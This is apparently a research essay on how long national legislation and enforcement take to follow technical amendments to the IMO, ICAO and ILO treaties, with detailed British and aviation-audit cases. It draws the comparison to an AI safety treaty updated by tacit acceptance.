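# How long national law takes to catch up after international technical amendments enter into force, and what that means for an AI safety treaty

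## What has to happen before an international amendment binds a company?

Treaties on technical subjects usually keep their detailed rules in annexes, so that member states can change them without ratifying a new treaty each time. Many of these treaties use tacit acceptance, a procedure under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date. Two United Nations agencies have used it for decades: the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which oversees the treaties on ship safety and marine pollution, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. These agencies can set the date on which a new rule takes effect between states, but making a shipowner or an airline follow it takes national law and then someone with the authority to inspect. How long these national steps take matters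 for an AI safety treaty updated by tacit acceptance, because AI developers are companies rather than states.

### How silence came to count as consent

Under IMO's early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how its treaties work, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed this rule. Its Article VIII, which South Africa reprints in a schedule to its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, treats a government that does nothing as having accepted the amendment.

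The first step is adoption, the vote that fixes the amendment's text. States may then reject the amendment during a set period called the objection window. If too few object to block it, the amendment counts as accepted when the window closes. It enters into force six months later, which means it starts to bind states under international law. Article 16 of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, works in nearly the same way; its text is in a schedule to another South African statute, the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*. Article 90 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), signed in 1944 and known as the Chicago Convention, sets out a similar procedure for aviation.

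| | SOLAS, Article VIII | MARPOL, Article 16 | Chicago Convention, Article 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to adopt | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of the ICAO Council |
| Objection window | Two years, or another period of at least one year | At least ten months | Three months, or longer if the Council so decides |
| Objections that block the amendment | More than one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | At least one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | A majority of all member states |
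| Further wait under the treaty | Six months | Six months | None |
| Shortest total (arithmetic) | 18 months | 16 months | 3 months |

These periods apply to amendments to the technical annexes. Changes to the articles of SOLAS or MARPOL, or to the first chapter of the SOLAS annex, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. The tonnage test, which has no equivalent in aviation, gives a few states with very large ship registers more blocking power than many states with small ones.

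Governments hardly ever block an amendment, though. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that no amendment has met with majority disapproval in more than 70 years. *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V To The International Convention*, an entry in a University of Oregon treaty database, covers a MARPOL change that drew no notified objections, so it counted as accepted on 1 February 2005 and entered into force on 1 August. For most amendments, the objection window is in effect a notice period. Ministries could use it to draft national law, and much of the later delay depends on whether they do.

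Actual waits range from close to the minimum to well above it. IMO puts the wait at 18 to 24 months for most amendments. In May 2014 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted changes to the code on life-saving appliances, and IMO set 1 July 2015 as the date of acceptance, which puts entry into force at the start of 2016. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) records that the committee also brought back a four-year cycle for SOLAS amendments at that session. A cycle spares shipowners frequent small changes, but an amendment that just misses one date may have to wait for the next. Circulars from Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority, MPA (2025) and MPA (2026), give the same date, 1 January 2028, for SOLAS changes from two successive committee sessions.

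A single government can also stay out of an amendment that binds everyone else. Under SOLAS, a state that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but other parties may then refuse to recognize its ships' certificates on that subject. A state can instead give notice, before entry into force, that it will not apply the amendment for up to a year, and other parties must then keep recognizing its certificates. This second option seems to let a state apply the amendment late without breaking the law. MARPOL lets a party declare that an amendment to an annex will bind it only with its express approval. In aviation, a state files a "difference", a notice under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention that its rules or practice depart from a standard.

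### One amendment, from the vote to the survey

In June 2023 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted a ban on firefighting foam that contains PFOS, a long-lived and toxic industrial chemical. The window for objections closed on 1 July 2025, and the amendment entered into force six months later, on 1 January 2026. The international part of the process took about two years and seven months.

The next step is transposition, which means putting the international rule into national statutes or regulations. In the United Kingdom, this added no delay for one change to the fire protection rules. *MGN 713 (M) Fire protection regulations*, a government notice to the shipping industry, gives 1 January 2026 as the date for the change in both SOLAS and the British fire protection regulations of 2023. National law can keep the two dates the same by using an ambulatory reference, a clause that points to the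 international text as amended from time to time.

*Upcoming IMO requirements entering into force in 2026* (2025), from the Polish ship classification society Polski Rejestr Statków, states that new ships must comply from delivery and existing ships at their first survey on or after 1 January 2026. A survey is the periodic inspection on which a ship's certificates depend. For an older ship, an official may therefore first be able to check the foam and enforce the ban many months after entry into force. The owner is not late in such a case, because the amendment itself allows until the survey. A ship that carried the old foam in March 2026 with a survey due in November was within the rules. SOLAS also has a broader allowance. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction starts on or after the day the amendment enters into force.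 Any count of national delay has to exclude these built-in periods.

Aviation adds one more date, the day an amendment becomes *applicable*, when states should be applying it. ICAO sets this later than the day the amendment becomes *effective*, when states can no longer disapprove it. The Council usually adopts amendments in March. They become effective about four months later and applicable in November, about eight months after adoption. The November date matches one of the common dates when states publish changes to aeronautical information.

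ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 53 to Annex 11* (2024), a letter to governments about air traffic services, shows the timetable at work. Part of the amendment helps controllers, airlines and rescue centres reach each other when an aircraft is in distress. The Council adopted it on 18 March 2024. States had until 22 July to disapprove, and the letter spells out that ICAO will take no reply as no disapproval. They had until 28 October to report differences, and the amendment became applicable on 28 November. (Article 38 itself gives a state sixty days from adoption to report that it will not change its rules, or to indicate what it proposes to do. The letter is dated 29 April, when 42 of those days had gone.)

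In the same letter, ICAO estimated that implementing the distress provisions would take one to two years. That covers changes to national regulations and procedures, staff training, and an assessment afterwards. ICAO does not say when that period starts, but even if it starts at adoption, ICAO's estimate means the work would finish four to sixteen months after the applicability date.

### Why the state is bound and the shipowner is not

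A treaty is an agreement among states, and the duties in these texts fall on "Contracting Governments" or "each contracting State". Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits states to work together to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. Under Article 12, each state undertakes to keep its own rules of the air as close as possible to the international ones and to ensure that violators are prosecuted. Because airlines are not parties to the Convention, an airline that ignores a new standard breaks the law only if national law already contains that standard. The exception is flight over the high seas, where Article 12 applies the international rules of the air directly, though states are still responsible for prosecution.

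There is some room for argument about how firmly an aviation standard binds even the state. In its 2024 letter, ICAO describes standards as having "a conditional binding force", which applies only if the state has not filed a difference. Panama went further when it signed the convention, recording its understanding that the technical annexes were only recommendations.

Shipping works in much the same way. IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. The flag State, where the owner has registered the ship, enforces the rules on its own fleet and sets the penalties. Other governments have a more limited role through port State control, the inspection of foreign ships in their ports. An officer with clear grounds to think that a ship does not match its safety certificate can stop it from sailing until it is safe. If an offence takes place in international waters, the flag State imposes the penalty.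 One shipowner may therefore answer to several governments, which may update their laws at different times.

Whether a government has to legislate depends on its country's constitution. In some countries, such as France and the Netherlands, a ratified and published treaty can become part of domestic law without a separate act of parliament, and a court can apply a provision directly if its wording is precise enough. Lawyers call such a provision self-executing. In the United Kingdom and most of the Commonwealth, private parties have no new duties under a treaty until legislation imposes them.

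IMO treats its own treaties as if every country belonged to the second group. "IMO treaties are not self-executing and require domestic legislation", IMO (2017) wrote in an account of a workshop for legal drafters. Its law institute in Malta made the same point in IMLI (2025), as did an IMO notice of January 2026, reposted by the website Sea and Job. The claim is probably too sweeping as a statement about every constitution, but it holds up much better as practical advice, because technical rules leave out details needed for enforcement. The ban on PFOS foam specifies what a ship may not carry. Even if direct effect makes the ban part of national law, the government still has to decide which agency inspects for the foam, what powers its officers have on board, and how large the fine is. Courts in most legal systems will not punish anyone for breaking a rule that had no penalty attached at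 the time.

Inspectors notice when national law lags behind an international amendment. At the 2017 workshop, Jane Florence Otieno, a participant from Kenya, described seafarers asking officials, "where do you derive your authority from?"

Governments that do legislate use different methods. South Africa attaches the treaty text to an act of parliament as a schedule. Singapore's MPA gives effect to SOLAS amendments through its merchant shipping regulations, which rank below the statute. In a course for common-law countries, IMO taught drafters that some treaty provisions belong in the principal act, while technical rules can go into subordinate legislation. The choice affects speed because a minister can generally change a regulation faster than a parliament can change an act.

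### A late law and a late inspection

Two delays can follow an amendment's entry into force (or, for ICAO standards, its applicability date). The *domestic lag* is the time from that date until an authority can enforce the rule under national law. The *enforcement lag* is the further time until inspectors, procedures and penalties make the national rule effective.

Suppose an amendment enters into force on 1 January, a country's regulations follow on 1 September, and its inspectors start checking for the new equipment on 1 March of the next year. The domestic lag is eight months and the enforcement lag is six. A shipowner without the equipment goes unpenalized in both periods, for different reasons. An inspector who comes aboard in June can point to the treaty but has no national rule to enforce. From September the owner is breaking the law, but no one checks until March. New legislation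 ends the domestic lag but does little to shorten the enforcement lag, because inspections require money and trained staff.

Direct effect can therefore shift a delay without removing it. The domestic lag is zero if the constitution makes the amendment national law the day it enters into force and some authority can act on it, for example by withholding a certificate. But the country may still spend a year setting fines and training its surveyors, which counts as enforcement lag.

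IMO and ICAO make much the same distinction between writing national rules and putting them into practice. A code that IMO (2011) adopted for its member states, and has since replaced, lists legislation, implementation and enforcement as separate issues. ICAO reminds governments that compliance "generally extends beyond the issuance of national regulations" and also requires staff, equipment and effective enforcement. ICAO's forecast of one to two years for the distress provisions covers rule-making and training together, so it doesn't show how long either takes alone.

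A late law is by far the easier of the two to see. Governments publish dated legislation, and IMO has audited its members' performance since 2006, with audits compulsory since January 2016 (IMO, *Member State Audit Scheme*). IMO has reported that the audits show implementing legislation is incomplete or missing in many countries.

Some governments publish tables that match treaty amendments to the national laws implementing them. *Status of implementation into Romanian legislation of mandatory IMO instruments* (2023), from Romania's naval authority (ANR), matches SOLAS amendments of 1981, 1983 and 1988 to a government ordinance of 2000. This suggests a gap of up to nineteen years after adoption, although earlier Romanian rules may have covered some of the same requirements. The table does not show when inspections began.

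## How late does national law follow amended shipping rules?

Romania's table covers only one country, while the broadest evidence on late shipping law comes from IMO's audits of its member states. The audits show that the problem recurs across states, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it lasts. The best evidence on duration is a handful of national cases with dates. Britain has by far the fullest set because a parliamentary committee spent years asking ministers why they were late.

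### What IMO's auditors count

IMO amended eight of its own treaties in 2013 and 2014 to make its audits compulsory. The audits cover nine instruments, including SOLAS and MARPOL, and are based on a code on how governments should carry out IMO treaties. Other member governments nominate the auditors, who check whether the audited state has put the treaty rules into its own law, has the staff to apply that law, keeps proper records and reviews its own performance.

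The auditors record a *finding* when the evidence shows that a state does not meet a mandatory requirement. An *observation* is a milder comment on something the state could do better. IMO makes each state responsible for a programme of action to deal with the findings against it.

IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* cites the secretariat's study of 68 compulsory audits from 2016 to 2019. The secretariat had earlier analysed the first batch of audits and identified five main areas where findings and observations recurred. Two IMO committees endorsed the results.

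The IMO secretariat's *Analysis of the first consolidated audit summary report*, which covers 18 audits from 2016, names delay in issuing tacitly accepted amendments as national law as one of the main difficulties with legislation. It also mentions the time states need to pass and publish new rules, and an apparent shortage of people qualified to help write them. Tacit acceptance makes these weaknesses easier to see, because an amendment takes effect on a fixed date whether or not national law is ready. Where a treaty requires express acceptance, a government can finish its national law before accepting the amendment.

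IMO's *Circular Letter No.4919*, a later batch of audit summaries, describes a state that had not brought IMO's mandatory instruments into its law on time. The state blamed a lack of money, staff and training. It also admitted that it had not properly assigned the job of publishing decrees in the official gazette, and the rules could not take full effect without publication. It promised a dedicated unit to track every IMO instrument and amendment and when each entered into force. Presumably nobody had been doing this reliably. IMO does not name the state, so outsiders cannot look up the decrees to work out how late they were.

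IMO has since finished its first audit cycle, having audited 168 states, or 94% of its membership, according to an announcement that the industry association Shipping Australia (2026) reprinted in August 2026. The second cycle starts in July 2027, and IMO plans to add continuous monitoring of its members, which might help it detect late laws. The first cycle took about ten years, and an auditor who visits a state once in that time can catch a law that is missing during the visit, but may have no reason to report one that arrived six years late and is now in force.

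The larger limitation is that audits record failures but not how long they have lasted. A regulation that is fourteen months overdue and one that is fourteen years overdue can each produce a single finding. IMO's audit analyses do not give an average delay, and there seems to be no public dataset that matches each amendment's entry into force with the date of the national law in each country. Someone could build one for the large flag States, since both sets of dates are mostly public, but it would be slow work because a single national regulation often implements many amendments at once, and a single amendment may need changes to several regulations. Until then, estimates of the delay have to come from individual countries.

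### Britain's thirteen overdue instruments

Britain puts most of its detailed shipping rules in statutory instruments, regulations that ministers make under powers in an act of Parliament. The House of Lords committee that examines these instruments, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, complained repeatedly that maritime ones were late. The Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Randerson said the problem went back to 2016. The Department for Transport had originally meant to clear it by 2020.

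On 14 September 2021, the transport minister Baroness Vere told Parliament that her department had completed 13 of the 43 maritime instruments it had to deliver (Hansard, 2021). It expected to complete nine more by early 2022, which left 21 for the rest of 2022 and 2023.

Five weeks later the maritime minister, Robert Courts, gave the committee a much smaller number. In the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), he put the backlog at 13 instruments, counting only legislation that international rules already required and Britain had not yet made. He separately counted seven overdue domestic measures, which ministers wanted but no international rule required. He also gave a total of 33 at the hearing, apparently by counting the 13 twice. He promised to clear the backlog by the end of 2023.

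Courts's definition is close to what *domestic lag* measures, so the 13 are the relevant count here. But one instrument can cover many amendments. One of the 13 had to catch up with amendments from 20 separate IMO resolutions, so the number of overdue changes was much larger than 13. Shipping accounted for 20 of the department's 29 outstanding instruments across all forms of transport, while roads accounted for five, and aviation and rail for two each. Courts attributed the burden partly to IMO, which constantly produces new rules.

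The air pollution regulations, first on the list, show what a country lacks while its law is late. They brought in MARPOL's limit of 0.5% sulphur in ships' fuel and stricter standards for nitrogen oxides from new engines. Before these regulations, British inspectors who found a foreign ship burning dirty fuel could record a deficiency, detain the ship temporarily or order it to empty its tanks, and Britain could refuse a serious offender access to its ports. But inspectors could act only when the ship was in port or at anchor, and they could not use the criminal courts to have the owner fined. The new regulations added fines, including for ships passing through British waters.

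In the September debate Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer, asked why a 2008 international agreement had taken 13 years to reach British law. Much of that time was notice that the agreement gave the industry, since the 0.5% limit did not apply worldwide until January 2020. British law was therefore about 20 months late on the day of the debate, which is still a long time for a government that had known the date for years.

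### Twenty resolutions on fire

The longest delay on the list concerned fire safety. Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023* (2023) records the Lords debate of 2 May 2023 on regulations to replace British rules last updated in 2003. IMO had since agreed amendments in 20 resolutions, with Britain's support, but none of the amendments was in British law. They covered areas such as cabin balconies, gas-measuring equipment on tankers, fire tests for materials and the spaces where ships carry vehicles.

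Baroness Scott of Needham Market, a Liberal Democrat, asked the House to regret "a 20-year delay". She later withdrew the motion, and the House approved the regulations. The British rules were about 20 years old, but no single amendment was that overdue. Lord Greenway, a crossbench peer, dated the earliest of the changes to 2004. A SOLAS amendment cannot enter into force less than 18 months after the vote, so even one that IMO agreed in January 2004 would not have bound Britain until mid-2005. The longest possible domestic lag is therefore about 18 years. For the most recent changes, which dated from 2020, the lag was little more than three years at most. If the 20 resolutions had been spread evenly over the period, the average lag would have been around ten years. This is only a rough guide, because the minister did not go through the dates in the debate.

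Parliamentary procedure took up very little of this time. The government published the regulations in draft on 22 November 2022 and laid them before Parliament on 3 March 2023, and the Lords approved them two months later. The whole process took a little over five months, including an extra period of scrutiny that Brexit had made necessary.

Vere denied that the gap had stopped Britain from enforcing fire safety. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, the authorities could already prosecute if a ship was dangerously unsafe, or if its owner had not taken all reasonable steps to operate it safely. But I would not give these powers too much weight as a substitute.

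A prosecutor who relies on them has to show that the ship, or the way its owner ran it, was unsafe overall. Under a specific regulation, the prosecutor normally only has to show that the ship does not meet the standard. Vere herself said that the industry needed the new regulations for certainty about offences and penalties, and they also let Britain enforce the updated standards on foreign ships in its waters. Most of the British ships concerned apparently met those standards already, which reduced the danger but did not close the gap in the law.

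She explained the delay by saying that the department had put other work first, because it had a large legislative programme and too few policy staff, analysts and lawyers. She said parliamentary time was also short, and that there is often little time between the final text of an amendment and its entry into force. Courts had estimated that a technical instrument takes about two years to go from announcement to the statute book, with most of that spent on policy work before drafting starts. IMO usually leaves 18 to 24 months between adoption and entry into force, so a department that began on the day of adoption and took two years would finish on time or up to six months late. Short notice can explain a delay of that size, but the fire regulations were late by many times as much.

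### The end-2023 target

The rest of the list shrank slowly.

| Date | Instruments still to be made, of the 13 | Government's target for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 13 | End of 2023 |
| April 2022 | 9 | End of 2023 |
| December 2022 | 6 | End of 2023 |
| May 2023 | 4 | End of 2023 |
| September 2023 | 3 | Spring 2024 |
| November 2024 | 0 | |

For most of this period the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee seemed satisfied. Its *22nd Report of Session 2022–23* (2022) welcomed "steady progress" and printed a letter from Vere setting out where each instrument stood. On 6 September 2023 she still told the committee that the work was on track, but twelve days later she wrote that the department would miss its deadline.

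That second letter is in the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *53rd Report of Session 2022–23* (2023). Three instruments remained. One, containing special measures to enhance maritime safety, had taken longer than expected because officials needed more time to work out new offences and penalties. Vere now planned to make it by the end of January 2024. The other two, on cargoes and on dangerous goods, had not yet reached public consultation, and she expected them in spring 2024. The committee replied that the delay caused it "grave concerns" about the department's ability to manage its legislation.

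In a letter to Randerson of 13 November 2024, the transport minister Lord Hendy confirmed that every international measure on the 2021 list was now in British law. The department had therefore taken up to three years to clear the list after Courts presented it, on top of each instrument's existing delay. Hendy (2024) wrote that outside factors and the needs of stakeholders could still cause "small delays" in future.

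His assurance covered only the measures that the department had identified in 2021. The government could eventually clear that fixed list while still falling behind on newer amendments. Its record on those newer amendments is a fairer test of whether Britain now implements amendments on time.

### Has Britain kept time since?

| Amendment | Entry into force | British law | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|
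| Exemption for unmanned barges | 1 November 2022 | Instrument due before Parliament on 5 December 2022 | One to two months |
| Carbon-intensity and efficiency rules | 1 November 2022 | Still a draft in December 2022, due in early 2023 | At least two months |
| Most SOLAS amendments of January 2024 | 1 January 2024 | Updates itself on the same day | None |
| Maritime labour amendments of 2022 | 23 December 2024 | Draft regulations of January 2026 | About 14 months, and longer for some |

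The barge case is the mildest of the late cases. MARPOL's survey and certificate rules applied even to barges with no engine, fuel tank, crew or passengers, which pose little or no risk of pollution. IMO agreed to let governments exempt these barges starting on 1 November 2022. The department planned to lay its instrument before Parliament on 10 October so that British law would change on the same day as MARPOL, but postponed this to 5 December because of the national mourning after Queen Elizabeth II died.

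Vere described this as a delay of one month, but she was counting to the day when Parliament would receive the instrument. The original plan had allowed 22 days between that step and the change in the law. With the same interval, the exemption would have started on about 27 December, eight weeks late. The delay was bad luck, though the plan had left almost no time for setbacks. The consequences were small, since a late exemption means some unnecessary surveys rather than more pollution.

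In June 2021 IMO adopted two carbon measures under MARPOL, one that grades ships on their carbon intensity and another that sets efficiency requirements for existing ships. Vere told the committee in December 2022 that the British instrument was on track for early 2023 and was "not part of the backlog". Strictly speaking she was right, because it was not on the 2021 list. But the amendments had entered into force on 1 November, so by Courts's definition they were overdue when she wrote. Ships did not have to meet the new requirements until January 2023, so the practical gap was shorter than the legal one. Even so, a new backlog had begun to form while the department was still working through the old one.

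Two other changes in the same letter had built-in delays that allowed for some lateness in national law. A ban on heavy fuel oil in Arctic waters formally entered into force in November 2022 but would not apply to any ship until July 2024 at the earliest, and the department intended to use those 20 months. New controls on cybutryne, a chemical in the paint that keeps marine growth off ships' hulls, were due on 1 January 2023. Before it could write the regulations, the department needed the power to do so from an Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers make through the Privy Council. It expected to have the order on 14 December, 18 days before the deadline. But existing ships had until the next scheduled renewal of their coating to comply, so a delay of a few weeks would have affected few of them.

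Britain updates its law most promptly when it uses ambulatory references. In September 2023 Vere wrote that these references would automatically bring the vast majority of the SOLAS amendments due on 1 January 2024 into British law. Without them, the department would have needed several more instruments that year.

### The maritime labour amendments

The most serious recent delay involves the Maritime Labour Convention, which sets minimum working and living conditions for seafarers. The convention belongs to a different organisation, the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also uses tacit acceptance to update the convention's detailed rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, travel restrictions kept many seafarers on board for months longer than planned, and some could not get medical care or go ashore. In response, the ILO's conference approved eight amendments on 6 June 2022, and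 they entered into force on 23 December 2024.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Maritime Labour Convention and Miscellaneous Amendments)* (2026) acknowledges "with regret" that British implementation is about 14 months late. That is an average of sorts, as the eight amendments fared very differently:

- Two needed new rules, which are in the draft regulations of January 2026. Shipowners must give seafarers access to social connectivity, such as the internet, and must provide a balanced diet.
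- Two were already in British legislation. They require protective equipment that fits the wearer and free drinking water.
- Two matched existing British practice, on medical care ashore and on sending seafarers home, and the department saw no need to legislate.
- Two have to wait for another instrument. One obliges recruitment agencies to tell seafarers how they are protected if an agency or shipowner fails to meet its obligations. The other concerns the name on a ship's financial security documents.

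Half of the amendments therefore had almost no domestic lag, while a quarter will be more than 14 months late. A count of late *instruments* would not show this difference.

The government had more than 30 months between the ILO's vote and entry into force, so short notice cannot explain the delay. It opened its public consultation on 11 December 2024, twelve days before the amendments took effect. It laid draft regulations in September 2025, but a legal review then found that the powers they cited did not cover all of the changes. When Parliament repealed the European Communities Act, it removed a general power that the department used to rely on. The government withdrew the draft and laid a smaller one on 27 January 2026, leaving the remaining changes to be made under new powers in the Employment Rights Act 2025.

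The enforcement lag should be short by comparison, because the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which inspects ships in Britain, already checks compliance with the convention. The department expects the agency to add the new requirements to those inspections.

Britain implemented the original convention on time. It ratified on 7 August 2013, and its legislation took effect exactly a year later, when the convention began to bind it. A government that ratifies a treaty can choose when to do so and prepare the law beforehand, whereas other states in effect choose the date of a tacit amendment. This probably explains part of the delay with amendments, but governments can also be late with treaties they have ratified. In the fire debate, Scott mentioned a 1958 ILO convention on seafarers' identity documents that counts fishermen as seafarers. Britain had only just brought its regulations into line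 with it, 65 years later.

### Is Britain unusual?

At the 2021 hearing the Earl of Lindsay asked Courts why other countries had found it easier to implement new requirements quickly. Courts answered that he could not say without understanding how those countries were governed and resourced. Neither offered evidence that other countries were quicker. IMO's secretariat named late promulgation as a main difficulty in the first audits, so Britain is unlikely to be alone in being late. Britain's delays are so well known partly because a committee kept asking about them.

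The United States was also late with at least one important change. In June 2010, governments meeting in Manila adopted a major revision of the rules on seafarers' training and certificates, which entered into force on 1 January 2012. The US Coast Guard published its final rule on 24 December 2013, and the rule took effect on 24 March 2014, nearly 27 months after the revision entered into force. During a transition period that ran until 2017, however, governments could still issue certificates under the old rules to seafarers who had begun their training or sea service before July 2013. The late rule therefore changed little at first for many American seafarers.

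Romania's gap of up to 19 years is measured from adoption, unlike the gap of about 18 years in the British fire case. Britain had no domestic lag on most of the SOLAS amendments of January 2024, so its own lags vary as much as those between any countries in these cases.

These cases don't give a reliable average, because late regulations are easier to find than punctual ones: people complain about them, for instance in House of Lords debates. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for the domestic lag when a ministry has to write new regulations and gives them ordinary priority. That range rests mainly on how long Britain took to implement the sulphur limit and the labour amendments. The American training rule took a little longer, and a larger sample could easily move the estimate in either direction.

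## How late are states in applying amended aviation standards?

Governments must report their own lateness in applying aviation standards, which gives researchers evidence they lack for shipping. A state whose rules do not match an amended standard must file a difference with ICAO, which asks when the state expects to comply. ICAO also audits how well states oversee aviation safety and publishes average scores. The audits show how many states are poorly equipped to update their rules on time, and a list of differences that the European Union drew up in 2020 has enough dates to estimate how late a large regulator expected to be. Neither the filings nor the audits give an average delay in months.

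### What governments had to report about one amendment

In an April 2024 letter about air traffic services, ICAO asked governments to notify it of any disapproval by July and of any differences between their national rules and the amended standards by 28 October, a month before the amendment became applicable. Every government had to reply about differences, even if only to confirm that it would have none.

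A disapproval works like a vote against the amendment, which goes ahead for every state unless a majority disapproves. A difference applies only to the state that files it. ICAO warned governments that disapproving "does not constitute a notification of differences", so a government that votes against an amendment, loses and keeps its old rules must also file a difference. A government that supports an amendment may also have to file one if its regulations will not be ready in time.

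The report on differences covers much more than the latest change. Each government had to compare its rules and practices with the whole of Annex 11, the part of the Chicago Convention on air traffic services, as amended 53 times. It also had to give the dates by which it would comply. ICAO sorts differences into three categories:

- **Category A:** the national rule is stricter than the standard.
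- **Category B:** the national rule is different in character, or achieves the same aim by other means.
- **Category C:** the national rule is less protective, or the state has implemented only part of the standard or none of it.

A state whose law is late belongs in category C, which explicitly includes states that have not yet issued any regulation. It also includes states that have updated their regulations but not their practices, so it covers the enforcement lag as well as the domestic lag. A state has nothing to report on activities that do not take place there, so a country with no aircraft industry can ignore the standards on aircraft design.

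ICAO attached a list of the steps a government would need to take: choose a rule-making procedure, draw up a national plan, draft and adopt the new regulations, then file any differences, publish the significant ones and train its staff. Governments had six months from the date of the letter to file differences. If ICAO's estimate of one to two years for the distress provisions is right, even a conscientious government would often have to file a difference and withdraw it later.

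### How a difference makes a delay lawful

An ICAO standard binds a state only to the extent that the state has not filed a difference. Suppose a government tells ICAO in October that it has no regulation on contacting airlines about aircraft in distress and expects to have one in eighteen months. Its air traffic controllers will have no new duty under national law on 28 November. National law would lag just as long if the government had not replied at all, but the government would then be in breach of Article 38, which requires states to report such differences.

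Filing differences also helps foreign airlines, which can plan around a missing rule if they know about it. ICAO passes the differences on to other governments and says their main purpose is to ensure that airlines and agencies know where national rules depart from the standards.

Article 38 sets no deadline for ending a difference. In its guidance, ICAO asks for "any date" by which the government plans to comply, which allows for governments that have no such plan. States should keep their entries up to date until the difference disappears, but they can renew an old entry by confirming that it still applies. SOLAS is stricter about delay, normally allowing a government only one extra year to apply a shipping amendment.

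Aviation's delays are hard to average because governments use the same form for a regulation that is six months late and for a standard they never intend to follow. Leaving out the open-ended cases would make states look faster than they are, but an average can't include them because those delays have no definite length.

Many governments also fail to report properly. ICAO told states in the 2024 letter that its Assembly and Council had repeatedly found the timeliness of notifications "not entirely satisfactory". According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. This is slightly better than in the previous three years, but up to 40% still lack one.

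States do much worse at telling pilots and airlines how their rules differ from the standards. ICAO found that 80% still have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the Aeronautical Information Publication, the official manual on flying in a country. So an airline that finds no differences listed in the manual can't safely conclude that the country follows the standards.

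### What the audit scores measure

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its audits from 2022 to 2024 used a list of 790 questions. Each question covers one of eight "critical elements" of oversight (such as regulations, qualified staff or surveillance) in one of eight areas (such as pilot licensing or airworthiness). A state's overall score, called *effective implementation*, is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

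That is also the global average. At the end of 2024 the average for 159 states was 68.67%, up from 62.47% in 2014. But ICAO (2025), a progress report to the ICAO Assembly, gives 67.71% for the same date, and neither document explains the difference. Both documents give the same figures, to two decimal places, for the weakest areas and elements, so they probably draw on the same audits. One of the overall averages may be an error, or ICAO may have calculated it for a slightly different group of states. The 68.67% figure is safer to use because ICAO says which group it covers, though a gap of about one point matters little here.

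The average includes older results than its date suggests. ICAO carried out 97 activities in those three years, including workshops, so at least 62 of the 159 states were not audited then. Their scores rest largely on earlier visits.

The questions are also out of date by the time auditors ask them, so a state can score well without having adopted the latest amendments. Auditors used the 2020 edition throughout the period, and the next edition applies only to audits that start after 1 July 2025. ICAO does not plan to change the questions at all for the distress provisions of 2024. A state could ignore those provisions for years without lowering its score, unless an auditor noticed the omission while asking about something more general.

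One third of ICAO's members still struggle to establish thorough procedures for amending their aviation laws or regulations in time to match the annexes. Some procedures lacked detail on what officials should do with letters from ICAO. Others did not involve the necessary technical and legal experts, had no realistic timetable, or left out some of the steps between spotting a change and publishing the new rule. ICAO also blames a shortage of qualified people to write the rules. About half of states lack adequate procedures for amending their airworthiness regulations.

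The auditors assessed states' procedures, not how promptly they adopted rules. A state with an excellent procedure can still be late if it has too few lawyers, and a small state with no procedure might copy a foreign rule within weeks. The one-third figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many states are likely to be late repeatedly.

ICAO reports that states which adopted or adapted their regulations from other sources have improved their scores on legislation, but 35% of them have no established process for updating those regulations when ICAO amends the annexes. Such a state can catch up on many years of amendments at once and then start falling behind again with the next one.

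### Regulations score better than enforcement

Effective implementation can also be calculated for each element. The table compares three elements and includes the regions with the best and worst scores for resolving safety issues.

| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
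| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 70.5% | 35.7% |

"Resolving safety issues" means getting airlines and others to correct the problems that inspectors find, with penalties if necessary. Worldwide, states score almost 18 points lower on this than on regulations. Their score for resolving safety issues rose by two points in a decade, compared with nine for regulations.

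West and Central Africa scores slightly higher than Europe on written regulations but only about half as high on resolving safety issues. If we compared only their regulations, the two regions would seem equally good at keeping up with ICAO. Over ten years, the African region's regulations score rose by 22 points, while its score for resolving safety issues rose by seven.

These percentages cannot be converted into months, because each one measures the share of satisfactory answers at the time of an audit, not how long a gap has existed or when it will close. A crude comparison still suggests that enforcement trails regulation by more than a year or two. With a lag that short, the 2024 enforcement scores should be close to the regulations score of 2022 or 2023, but the 2024 scores for surveillance and for resolving safety issues were both still below the regulations score of 2014.

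The comparison is imperfect, because the questions on enforcement may be harder to satisfy, but it suggests that in many states enforcement is missing altogether rather than a year or two behind. ICAO's more detailed findings support this. About 40% of states have not put in place procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, when an airline fails to fix known problems in time. About 45% have not finished setting up a programme to check that all their airlines follow the rules.

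States can also get worse at applying the standards. When ICAO had audited a state more than once since 2014, the score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15 points. Changes to the audit questions can lower a score too, since ICAO recalculates it with each new edition.

### When the European Union expected to comply

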